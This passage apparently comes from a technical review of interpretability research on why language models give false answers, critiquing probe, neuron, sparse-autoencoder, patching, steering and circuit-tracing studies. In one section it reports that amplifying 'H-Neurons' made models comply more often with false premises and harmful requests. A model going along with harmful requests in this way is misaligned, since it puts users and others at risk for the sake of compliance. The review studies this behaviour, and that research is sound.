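where θⱼ is the weight on neuron j. The second term, called an L1 penalty, pushes most weights to exactly zero. Neurons that kept a positive weight became the H-Neurons. They made up between 0.01 and 0.35 per thousand of each model's neurons, which for Gemma 3 4B is about 35.

On new TriviaQA questions, classifiers using H-Neurons identified false answers with 70–84% accuracy, compared with 56–68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. They also did better than the random-neuron classifiers on general questions from the Natural Questions dataset (63–72%) and on biomedical questions from BioASQ (66–76%). On questions about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap", their accuracy was above 86% in four models but 43% in Llama 3.1 8B, where the random-neuron classifier reached 51%.

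Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by a factor between 0 and 3 while the models responded to four kinds of prompt:

- questions with a false premise, such as one about the feathers of cats
- passages containing false information
- challenges to a correct answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?")
- harmful requests

Larger factors generally made the models go along with the prompt more often, although the rate fluctuated in some models. Gao and colleagues conclude that H-Neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request even when doing so compromises truth or safety, and that false answers are one result.

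This would help explain why a model answers at all when it could say "I don't know". But the experiments measured compliance, not whether the model gave fewer false answers to ordinary factual questions. The test with false passages is also ambiguous, because its benchmark counts following the passage as correct. For the birthday question, the relevant test is whether suppressing the H-Neurons makes "I don't know" more likely, and the experiments included nothing like it.

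The third claim in *H-Neurons* is that these neurons arise in pretraining. Gao and colleagues applied the classifiers they had trained on the chat models, unchanged, to the corresponding base models. The classifiers still separated right from wrong answers better than chance in all six, and AUROC on TriviaQA exceeded 0.86 in the Mistral models. The researchers also ranked neurons by how much their weights had changed after pretraining, from 0 for the most changed to 1 for the least. H-Neurons averaged about 0.97 in one Mistral model, but the lowest average among the Gemma and Llama models was about 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected of random neurons.

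The correlation between these neurons and false answers therefore exists before a model becomes an assistant. Gao and colleagues ran the scaling experiments only on the chat models, so the experiments don't show whether the neurons cause false answers in base models.

### The re-test on Gemma and MedGemma

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it. They used 2,000 questions from each of three datasets and again kept only questions that the model got right or wrong ten times out of ten. Very few neurons were enough to detect errors:

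| Questions | Gemma: neurons | Gemma: AUROC | MedGemma: neurons | MedGemma: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 9 | 0.81 | 4 | 0.74 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 0.97 | 7 | 0.96 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 0.63 | 2 | 0.61 |

Cavus and colleagues say that these results exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but they compare AUROC with accuracy, and the two are on different scales. The BioASQ score may also partly reflect a peculiarity of that dataset. The Gemma probe trained on BioASQ reached only 0.63 on TriviaQA and 0.65 on NQ-Open, whereas the one trained on TriviaQA reached 0.87 on BioASQ.

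Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered accuracy slightly, from 49.6% to 47.2% for Gemma on TriviaQA and from 48.6% to 47.7% for MedGemma on BioASQ. Both drops are statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues take them to confirm that the neurons have a causal effect. But if the neurons were producing false answers, switching them off should have raised accuracy, or at least turned some false answers into refusals. The scoring counted refusals as wrong, so it could not have detected a change from false answers to refusals.

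Intervening on random neurons from the same layers left Gemma at 48.2%, so only about one point of its drop is specific to the selected neurons. Doubling the selected neurons' activations also lowered accuracy slightly in both models. These results look more like a mild general disturbance than the removal of a cause of errors, and Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for general damage. Gao and colleagues' original selection differed because they chose λ partly by how well the model still answered TriviaQA questions with the neurons suppressed, which favours sets of neurons that are harmless to remove.

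The re-test also found that most of the selected neurons carry similar information to neurons that were not selected. Of the 22 selected in Gemma across the three datasets, 19 were strongly correlated (above 0.7 in absolute value) with at least one neuron that the regression had not selected.

For example, suppose neurons A and B always have the same activation, and the best prediction requires their weights to add up to 2. The regression could give A and B weights of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1. All three options give the same predictions and the same L1 penalty, because |2| + |0| = |1| + |1|. Now suppose B's activations happen to be 2% larger than A's in this sample. A weight of 1.96 on B alone then has the smallest penalty, so the regression selects B and gives A a weight of 0. In another sample, A's activations might be slightly larger, and the regression would select A. An L2 penalty,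 which adds up squared weights, would avoid this by giving the neurons nearly equal weights (0.98 for A and 1.00 for B), because 2² + 0² is twice as large as 1² + 1².

Cavus and colleagues found two signs that the choice of neurons was arbitrary. When they resampled the training data and repeated the selection, on average 45–69% of the neurons in either of two selections were in both. When they switched to an L2 penalty, at most a quarter of the selected neurons still ranked among the top. No neuron was selected for all three datasets, although TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four, far more than expected by chance.

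A list of H-Neurons is much less useful for explaining an error than it seems, because a neuron with zero weight may carry the same information as a selected one. If a selected neuron A and a zero-weight neuron B both contribute to a false answer, suppressing only A may change little because B remains active. A weak effect therefore doesn't rule out a role for the larger group of correlated neurons. A researcher would have to suppress them together to find out.

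### Predicting errors from sparse-autoencoder features

Features from a sparse autoencoder are easier to interpret than neurons, so they might show what a model represents when it is about to make something up. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) began with inputs that have little or no meaning. When they fed random noise to an image model, many of the resulting features corresponded to recognisable things, such as snow or bookshelves. Shuffling the words of ordinary text raised the average number of active features in layer 9 of a small language model, Pythia 160M, from 68 to 149. They suggest that models impose familiar concepts on inputs they cannot make sense of, and that this leads to hallucination.

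To connect features with false output, the researchers had Gemma 2B summarise 1,006 articles. A second model scored each summary from 0 to 1 for content that the article did not support. They then fitted a linear regression that predicted this score from the features active while Gemma processed the article, before it wrote any of the summary. Features from layer 11 explained about 27% of the variation in the score on new articles. These features also predicted with 73% accuracy whether a summary would score above or below the median.

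Finally, Suresh and colleagues suppressed the ten of 16,384 features that most influenced the prediction. The average score of the 252 highest-scoring summaries fell from 0.91 to 0.72. In one summary, Gemma had written that a review of elderly care in Wales would finish by the end of 2023, a date that was not in the article. Suppressing the features removed the date.

This is more direct evidence of causation than a probe provides, because changing the features changed the output. However, the researchers had picked the worst quarter of the summaries, and almost any disturbance is likely to improve the average of a group chosen for its extreme scores. Suppressing ten random features instead would show how much of the drop depends on the chosen ones. A summary can also score lower by being vaguer and making fewer claims.

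The summaries had to be faithful to an article, whereas a question like the one about Kalai's birthday requires the model to recall a fact. On TriviaQA, the feature-based method predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.71, barely better than the 0.69 from comparing the wording of several sampled answers. The shuffling experiment did not test whether text that activates more features leads to more false answers. Mila, the research institute where most of the team works, goes well beyond this evidence when it presents the method as "ready for deployment" in *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them*.

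### Errors or unfamiliar questions?

Models make more mistakes about obscure topics, so a probe that detected only obscurity would still predict errors fairly well.

How researchers select their data can make this problem worse. Gao and colleagues kept only questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, so every false answer in their training set came from a question the model could not answer, and every true answer came from an easy one. Their method would pick out a neuron that responds to unfamiliar questions just as readily as one that responds to false answers. Neurons of the first kind would probably also form in pretraining and respond to made-up medicines, as H-Neurons do in most of the models.

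Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by dividing errors into two types. A model that has learned little about Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", a guess that has little to do with her. If it completes the same sentence about Barack Obama with "Chicago", the answer is also false, but it draws on a real association, since Obama lived there.

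To tell the types apart, they blocked attention from the name to the rest of the prompt and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, and otherwise unassociated. On 12,293 prompts, Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues then tested how well different signals separate each type of error from correct answers:

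| Signal in Llama 3 8B | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on last token of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the name | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views, which come from outside the model, predict unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes do. For those errors, a high probe score is therefore weak evidence that the model represents its answer as false. Sparse autoencoders have also revealed features that respond to whether a model recognises a name, so a probe could easily detect familiarity.

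The results for associated errors are harder to interpret. Cheang and colleagues selected these errors because the model depended on the name about as much as it does for correct answers, so some of the similarity is built into the definition. However, they found the same similarity with other interventions, which they had not used to sort the errors. A score of 0.69 is also still clearly better than chance, and page views don't help here, so something other than popularity must be contributing.

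They also trained Llama to refuse the questions behind one type of error while still answering those it had got right. It refused 82% of new questions of the same type after training on unassociated errors, but only 33% after training on associated errors. If the model had a clear internal signal that "Chicago" was false, it should have learned to refuse such questions more easily.

The probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues do not settle the dispute, because they use activations from before the answer. With sampling, the same prompt can produce a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next, and such a probe gives both the same score. If one of DeepSeek-V3's three dates had been correct, the probe would have given it the same score as the other two. The probe measures how likely the model is to answer the question correctly, which may depend on how familiar the topic is or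 on a candidate answer that the model has already formed.

A fairer test compares right and wrong answers to the same questions. Bhandari and colleagues partly did this by including at most one right and one wrong answer per question in each test set. Question difficulty can therefore explain less of their results, which are indeed modest. Together, the studies suggest that probes mostly detect unfamiliarity and failed recall, and also pick up a weaker signal about the answer itself.

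Even that weaker signal would not show that a model has information about its error that it could use. The probe is a separate program, trained on thousands of labels that the model never receives. When a model gives a false birthday, a high score means that the hidden state resembles those that accompanied other errors. The score does not identify anything that would have changed the answer.

### Confidently wrong answers

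Familiarity cannot fully explain why a model gives a wrong answer to a question it can usually answer. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues looked for such errors in three open models. They counted a fact as known if the model gave the right answer in all six attempts, then asked again with a different introduction. Llama 3.1 8B normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox when it was instructed to be "truthful and meticulously accurate" and given a different sample question. The models answered wrongly on 4–14% of known facts, depending on the model and the introduction.

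The researchers measured the models' certainty in three ways. The first measure is the probability of the first token of the answer, and the second is that token's lead over the runner-up. The third, semantic entropy, measures how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning. For each measure, the researchers set the cut-off that best separated errors from correct answers. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts still counted as certain, depending on the model, dataset and measure.

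Different introductions tended to produce these confident errors on the same questions, so the errors are not just noise. When confidence was measured by token probability, the confident errors from two introductions overlapped by 26–41% on Natural Questions, compared with 5–14% for random sets of errors of the same size. Training a model as an assistant seems to make the problem worse. About a fifth of Mistral 7B's errors had a token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version and at least 0.9 in the assistant version.

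A developer who has a model abstain when its certainty is low will miss these confident errors. Simhi and colleagues found that probes lost much less of their effectiveness on them, and that training the probes on more of these errors helped further. This partly conflicts with the findings of Cheang and colleagues, whose probes did poorly on errors that resemble normal recall. The results may differ because the errors do. A model that says Obama was born in Chicago may never produce the right city, whereas Llama had given the right answer, the polar bear, six times out of six. A probe might detect that a new introduction has disrupted an answer the model usually gets right. Familiarity could still have some influence here, since the facts that a change of wording disrupts are probably ones the model has learned less firmly.

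Both *HACK* and the earlier *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* leave out errors in which a model gives a false answer with high certainty and never gives the right one, as with a learned misconception. In such cases, the hidden states may contain the least information that a probe could use to detect the error.

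## Changing hidden states to test causes

Researchers alter a model's hidden states while it is running to see what would have changed its answer. This comes much closer to an explanation than a probe does, but the results are easy to overinterpret, because altering hidden states can correct a false answer without undoing what caused it.

### Three interventions on one question

When researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B which planet has the largest volcano in the solar system, it answered Venus. The right answer is Mars, which has Olympus Mons. Glazer, Orgad and colleagues came across the error while switching off parts of the model to see how its factual answers changed (*Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, 2026).

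In ablation, a researcher replaces the output of one component, such as an attention head, with an uninformative value. Zero ablation uses zeros, and mean ablation uses the component's average output over many texts. If the answer changes, the component was necessary for the original answer, at least with the rest of the model unchanged. When Glazer and colleagues mean-ablated head 13 in layer 16, Llama answered "Mars" instead of "Venus", so the original answer depended on that head's output.

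Activation patching requires a second run for comparison. Suppose Llama wrongly answers "Venus" but correctly answers "Mars" when the same question follows a different introduction. If copying some activations from the "Mars" run into the "Venus" run changes the answer to "Mars", those activations were sufficient to correct it. The researcher can also copy activations from the "Venus" run into the "Mars" run. If the answer becomes wrong, the replaced activations were necessary for "Mars". If the new answer is "Venus", the copied activations were also sufficient to reproduce the error.

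In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call copying from the good run into the bad one denoising, and the reverse noising. They warn that the two can give very different results. Suppose the model needs heads A and B together to answer "Mars", and both go wrong in the "Venus" run. Restoring only one head won't correct the answer, but spoiling either one in the "Mars" run will break it. If one working head is enough, restoring either head corrects the error, but spoiling only one in the good run has no effect. A researcher who patches in only one direction can easily miss a component that matters.

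Steering adds a direction v to the residual stream with a chosen strength α:

h ← h + αv

Steering adds a direction to the model's hidden states, such as a sparse-autoencoder feature or the difference between average activations on two sets of texts. If steering changes the answer from "Venus" to "Mars", adding the direction is sufficient to change the answer, but the direction may have played no part in the original error. Removing a direction that was active in the original run is a better test of whether the answer depended on it.

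### How models recall facts

Early intervention studies mostly examined correct answers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, tested two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should be completed with "Apple". They blocked the last position from attending to certain words in a few neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell.

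Blocking attention to the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation before information about the subject.

Geva and colleagues then looked at what the model represents at the subject's last token. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the vectors of earlier layers. For "Iron Man", the highest-scoring words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the middle and upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words were related to the subject. When they zeroed the outputs of different modules, they found that most of these details came from early MLP layers.

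These results suggest that lower MLP layers first fill in details about the subject (enrichment), and upper attention heads then pick out the detail needed to answer the question (extraction). Geva and colleagues observed this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions. They excluded false answers, so their account describes successful recall, but it gave later researchers two steps to check for failures.

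### Missing details and failed selection

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, looked for failures at each step. They collected about 80,000 prompts, such as "The capital city of France is", each with one accepted answer. They took each model's most probable capitalised token as its answer and counted it as correct if it matched the start of the accepted answer.

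To classify an error, they applied the logit lens to the MLP outputs at the subject's last token. If the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they assumed that enrichment had worked and called the error an extraction hallucination. Otherwise they called it an enrichment hallucination.

| | Llama-2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
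| Number of errors | 25,478 | 31,110 | 23,831 |
| Enrichment hallucinations | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Extraction hallucinations | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

They then tested the classification with patching. The comparison run used the same prompt, but with random noise added to the subject's tokens. The researchers kept only noise that made the model favour the right answer over its original wrong one. They measured the strength of each error as

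y = log [P(wrong answer) / P(right answer)]

and averaged the effect of patching each layer's MLP and attention outputs on y. For enrichment hallucinations, the largest effects came from lower MLP layers at the subject. For extraction hallucinations, they came from upper attention layers just before the answer.

This is good evidence that errors differ in where the computation goes wrong, but the details of the experiment make the causes less certain. Noise can't give a model knowledge it lacks, so if the model knows nothing about a subject, noise probably favours the right answer by disrupting an association with the wrong one. In that case, the comparison run doesn't show successful recall. The paper is also inconsistent about the patching. It lists steps that copy activations from the original run into the noisy one, but interprets the results as if they were copied the other way. The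 stated cut-off for acceptable noise is y < 1, which would include cases where the wrong answer is still up to 2.7 times as probable as the right one. The intended cut-off was presumably y < 0.

Other measurements partly support the distinction. Adding noise failed to make the model favour the right answer 86% of the time for enrichment hallucinations, but only 45% of the time for extraction hallucinations. We would expect this difference if the right answer is already available in extraction hallucinations. Yu and colleagues also report that models are less certain during enrichment hallucinations, but the average entropy they give, which is higher when a model is less certain, is slightly lower for enrichment (4.54) than for extraction (4.76).

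Anyone who knows the right answer can apply the 1% rule to a single error, but the label is weak evidence about that error. For Llama-2, the top 1% contains 320 tokens, so "Mars" could rank behind 319 others and still count as retrieved. The right answer also has 32 chances to pass, one per layer. If its ranks were random and independent, it would pass about 27% of the time (1 − 0.99³²). Ranks in neighbouring layers are surely related, so the real rate of passes by chance is probably lower. Such passes can't account for 78% of Llama-2's errors, but they could still cause many individual errors to be mislabelled.

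A low rank doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact, because the model may have stored it and failed to retrieve it for this wording. Calderon and colleagues found such failures to be common. Enrichment errors made up more than twice as large a share of GPT-J's errors as of Pythia's. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-J knows less about the world, but GPT-J was slightly more accurate than Pythia. The difference may instead come from how well the logit lens works on each model. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the lens is only approximate, especially in early layers.

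Some of the answers counted as errors may be true. The paper's example of an extraction hallucination is the claim that Vladimir Nabokov was born in Russia. He was born in St Petersburg, Russia, so "Russia" presumably counted as an error because the reference answer was the city.

The patching results matter more than the label for explaining a single false answer. A researcher would have to patch the relevant layers on that question and check that the answer changes as the label predicts, because Yu and colleagues report only averages over many errors.

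They also fine-tuned the models to favour the right answer in both MLP and attention outputs. Llama-2 then correctly answered 47.6% of reworded training questions from Natural Questions, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the training supplied the right answers, so the improvement doesn't show what caused the original errors.

### Features for known and unknown names

Yu and colleagues tried to explain why a model fails to give the truth, while other researchers have studied why it answers at all. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish names a model knows something about from names it doesn't. They asked Gemma 2 models about thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, counted it as unknown if the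 model got every fact wrong, and left out the cases in between.

For every feature, they calculated how much more often it was active on one group than on the other:

s = (share of unknown names that activate it) − (share of known names that activate it)

The best features worked for all four types of name and came from the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented film "20 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

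Next, the researchers steered the chat version of the model on 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it refuse almost every time, while strengthening the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals. For example, the unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when the known-name feature was strengthened.

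They also removed the unknown-name direction from the model altogether. For a direction d of length one, they changed every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W ← W − W dᵀd

Refusals dropped sharply once no module could write anything along the direction d. Adding d produces refusals and removing it prevents many of them, and together these results are much stronger evidence than either alone. Steering with ten random features at the same strength served as a control. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

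The researchers also linked these features to factual recall. The attention heads that extract details about a subject attend less to unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even for known names, and strengthening the known-name feature increased it. These features may therefore affect both whether the model answers and whether it can recall the fact. Steering also slightly changed the model's yes-or-no answers about whether it was sure it knew a name.

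Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders trained on the base model, but the refusals came from the chat model. They conclude that later training probably reused an existing way of recognising names. Circuit-tracing research on a Claude model found a related mechanism in which recognising a name suppresses a default "can't answer" circuit.

These experiments suggest that a model may give a false birthday instead of abstaining because the name activated the known-name feature or failed to activate the unknown-name one. To test this on a particular error, a researcher should first measure both features in the original run. Steering alone would not be enough. Strengthening the unknown-name feature can make the model refuse to answer even about famous players, so if it then refuses to give Kalai's birthday, this doesn't show that it originally answered because the feature was weak. Neither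 feature would explain why the model chose 3 July.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature that predicts errors on questions the chat model does answer. It is active on phrases such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation". Its AUROC was 0.73, similar to that of many error probes, but the researchers did not test whether changing the feature prevents errors.

### A layer after which the error is fixed

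If an error develops as the model computes its answer, there might be a layer after which the model can no longer avoid it. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find this layer. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3 0.6B interprets "bank" as a financial institution, even though the word "river" shows that it means a riverbank.

At each layer, they use the logit lens at the last position to find the words that best match the residual stream. They divide these into words that fit the intended meaning, such as "water", and words that fit the competing one, such as "money". The contextual alignment score is

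CAS = Σ_fitting |a(v)| / Σ_all |a(v)|

where a(v) is the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the direction for word v. In the example, river words dominate at layer 15 but financial words have taken over by layer 23. Bhatia and colleagues define the commitment layer as the point, after the score has fallen below 0.8, from which it stays low until the end. They say that the model has by then "effectively locked into" the wrong interpretation.

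Researchers choose the commitment layer by looking at all the later layers, so by definition the score never recovers after it. To show that the error can no longer be corrected, they would have to intervene after that layer and fail to correct it. But if they copy the whole residual stream at the last position from a run with the right answer, even after the final layer, the model will produce the right answer, because it computes the next token from that vector alone. The commitment layer can therefore at most mark where the model's remaining layers stop reversing the error without intervention.

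The method also draws arrows between concepts to show which ones supported the answer. The researchers decide whether "finance" supports a later concept by replacing the prompt word that most strongly matches "finance" and measuring the change in the final output. This tests whether the prompt word matters, but because they never change the hidden state directly, it doesn't test whether the concept in the hidden state does.

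Across examples, the score at the final layer correlated strongly with whether the model made an error (r = −0.86). This is not very surprising, because the model uses almost the same calculation at that layer to choose its answer. Bhatia and colleagues also had a language model rate how faithful the explanations from different methods were. Explanations from their own method averaged 0.71, and those from causal tracing, a form of patching, came second with 0.59. But explanations scored higher if they named the clue the model should have used, and naming that clue does not identify what caused the model's answer. Their method is better suited to describing how an error develops than to finding its cause.

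### Components that are useful for other tasks

An intervention may reduce errors by weakening something the model needs for other purposes. Glazer and colleagues tested this with creative writing. They mean-ablated each attention head and each quarter of an MLP module in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, one at a time, and measured how much less creative the models' stories became. They scored creativity by how far the meaning shifted from sentence to sentence and, separately, by GPT-4's judgment of the stories.

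Glazer and colleagues then ablated each of the ten components that mattered most for creativity while the model answered factual questions. Several of these ablations raised accuracy far more than ablating a typical component from a control group of 200 random ones. The models' general ability to predict text hardly changed. They present only those of the ten whose ablation clearly raised accuracy more than the control ablations did, so it is hard to tell how often a component that supports creativity also contributes to errors.

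Steering gave similar results. The researchers had the models write stories from the same words with and without an instruction to be unconventional, and used the difference in average activations as a creativity direction. They then measured accuracy on TriviaQA:

| Steering strength α | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (less creative) | 54.2% | 50.0% |
| 0 | 50.2% | 45.0% |
| +2 (more creative) | 44.0% | 33.8% |

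The creativity direction was also similar to the difference between activations on wrong and right TriviaQA answers, with a cosine similarity of 0.69 in Llama and 0.74 in Qwen. But these answers came from different questions, so familiarity may partly explain the similarity, as with error probes.

Glazer and colleagues conclude that creativity and hallucination share internal mechanisms. The ablation and steering results support some overlap, but part of the improvement may come from a less creative model being better at giving the short answers the prompt required. The prompt specified a word or short phrase, and an answer counted only if it matched an accepted one. When asked how many members Nigeria's House of Representatives has, Llama answered that Nigeria has a unicameral legislature. After an ablation, it answered "360 members". The first answer was wrong about the legislature, but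 it also didn't give a number. In another case, Llama began describing a film when the question was about a release date.

In either case, the components are not specific to errors. H-Neurons raise the same issue, since changing them affected how readily models complied with many kinds of requests. Ablating a creative component can show that a false answer depended on it, but not that the component malfunctioned. It may have been doing what it usually does, which happened to produce a wrong answer to that question.

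### Why a changed answer may not reveal the cause

The result of a patching experiment depends on the comparison prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" identifies components that handle the landmark, while patching from the same sentence in Italian identifies components that handle the language. Patching between "is in the city of" and "is in the country of" identifies components that determine which fact the model retrieves. None of these experiments will find a component that behaves the same way in both prompts, even if the answer depends on it.

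The choice of comparison run matters even more for false answers, because there is often no obvious correct run to use. If a different introduction makes Llama say Mars instead of Venus, patching can show what the introduction changed, but not why Llama was close to saying Venus under either introduction. If the model never gives the right answer, researchers have to use a different question or add noise, so the two runs differ in much more than the error.

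Redundant pathways can also hide a component's importance. Heimersheim and Nanda describe cases in which ablating one attention head causes another to partly compensate. In one study, the second head made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original head appeared less than a third as important as it was.

Interventions can also produce activations that would never occur naturally. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives this as a reason to swap in activations from real inputs instead of using zero or mean ablation. Even real activations can be unnatural in a new context. Steering can produce much less natural activations. Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as large as the residual stream. Their random controls show that the effect depended on the direction, but not that the model ever uses the feature at such strength. When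 an intervention adds noise, the result can depend on the amount. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that with slightly less noise than an influential study had used, a model could still recover the right answer.

### Where a fact is stored and where editing works

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating information in a model shows where to edit it. They used ROME, a method that edits the weights of one MLP layer to make a model give a new answer. ROME's developers had chosen the layer with the help of causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a prompt, restores the original activations in one place, and measures how much the probability of the right answer recovers. For example, adding noise to "Space Needle" reduced the probability GPT-J assigned to Seattle as its location from 0.92 to 0.001.

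If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in those layers. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew, editing the model to replace each true answer with a false one. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, the tracing result alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. At layer 6, the default for the editing method ROME, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger tracing effect.

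Edit success varied little, because edits worked more than 96% of the time on average in every tested layer except the last. But this can't be the whole reason tracing explained so little of the variation. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% when the researchers used other measures of success, other editing methods, or other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact.

ROME could make GPT-J place a Spanish university in Sweden by changing almost any layer. Producing an error by changing a layer therefore doesn't show that the error normally starts there. Correcting an error this way doesn't show where it started either, since a change in one layer may override a mistake made in another.

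Hase and colleagues argue that tracing can still show which activations carry information about the fact during a run, but that these need not be the best place to intervene. They suggest that information builds up gradually over many layers, so an edit elsewhere can override it. Tracing also drew attention to the subject's last token, which was a better place to edit, on average, than other tokens.

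### What stronger evidence would look like

Later papers on methodology support the use of interventions but recommend more than one. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in both directions, varying the comparison prompt, and using path patching, which changes what one component sends to another while leaving the first component's other effects unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes evidence as strong when patching restores a behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. It also recommends patching unrelated states as a control.

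One successful intervention is not enough to explain Llama's false answer about the volcano. Ablating head 13 in layer 16 changed "Venus" to "Mars", but so did ablating head 24 in layer 15. The heads may form a chain, with the earlier one passing the later one information that favours Venus. Path patching could test this by blocking only that connection. Alternatively, Venus may have been only slightly more probable than Mars, so almost any small disturbance could have changed the answer. If hundreds of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 attention heads also produce "Mars" when ablated individually, neither head explains much about the error. If only these two do, a researcher could examine what they contribute and predict which other questions they will cause Llama to get wrong.

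## Tracing the computation behind a single answer

Path patching can show whether one attention head influences another, but a researcher must first suspect a connection between them. An attribution graph requires no such guess. It starts from one token of an answer and shows which features influenced it, which features influenced those, and so on back to the prompt. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used these graphs to study why one of its models credited a famous paper to the wrong person.

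### How to make an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method on two models: an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They begin by replacing the MLP layers with a more interpretable network called a cross-layer transcoder. Its features resemble those of a sparse autoencoder, but a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for a step of the computation. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

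aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁,ₗ a₁ + D₂,ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗ,ₗ aₗ

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, aₗ contains the activations of the features that read from it, and ŷₗ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU turns off any feature whose input falls below a threshold. Training sets the matrices E and D, rewarding accurate predictions and penalising large numbers of active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and about 235 are active on an average token.

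The transcoder's predictions are imperfect, and the errors build up from layer to layer. When the researchers replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with a transcoder, it predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. So for each prompt, they build a local replacement model with two corrections. They add error nodes, which contain the differences between the real MLP outputs and the transcoder's predictions. They also freeze the attention patterns, so that every head gives each position the same weight as in the original run. The local replacement model then matches the original's output exactly on that prompt, though it may compute that output differently.

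Freezing attention, along with the model's rescaling steps, makes the direct influence of one feature on another easy to calculate:

influence of s on t = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of feature s, and wₛₜ adds up all the direct routes from s to t through the residual stream and the attention heads. The influences on a feature add up to its total input.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each influence and scale the results so that the influences on each node sum to 1. If N is the matrix of these scaled influences, then

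B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence of every node on every other. N covers direct connections, N² covers paths through one intermediate node, and so on. Keeping only the nodes with the most influence on the output typically removes nine-tenths of them and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. A researcher then labels the remaining features and groups similar ones by hand.

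The graph describes the replacement model, so any inference from it about the original model is a hypothesis to test by intervention. For example, Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph suggests that "Texas" is an intermediate step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this by suppressing the Texas features and activating the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento".

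Some of these tests are nearly certain to succeed, because an intervention's direct effects on nearby features follow from the same weights that produced the graph. Those effects provide little evidence about whether the graph is right, so Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's output most important.

### Abstaining by default

When Haiku receives the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, it continues with "Pickleball". Batkin is an invented person, but a sentence like this in the training text would usually end with a sport. When a user asks in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and says it can't find a record of him.

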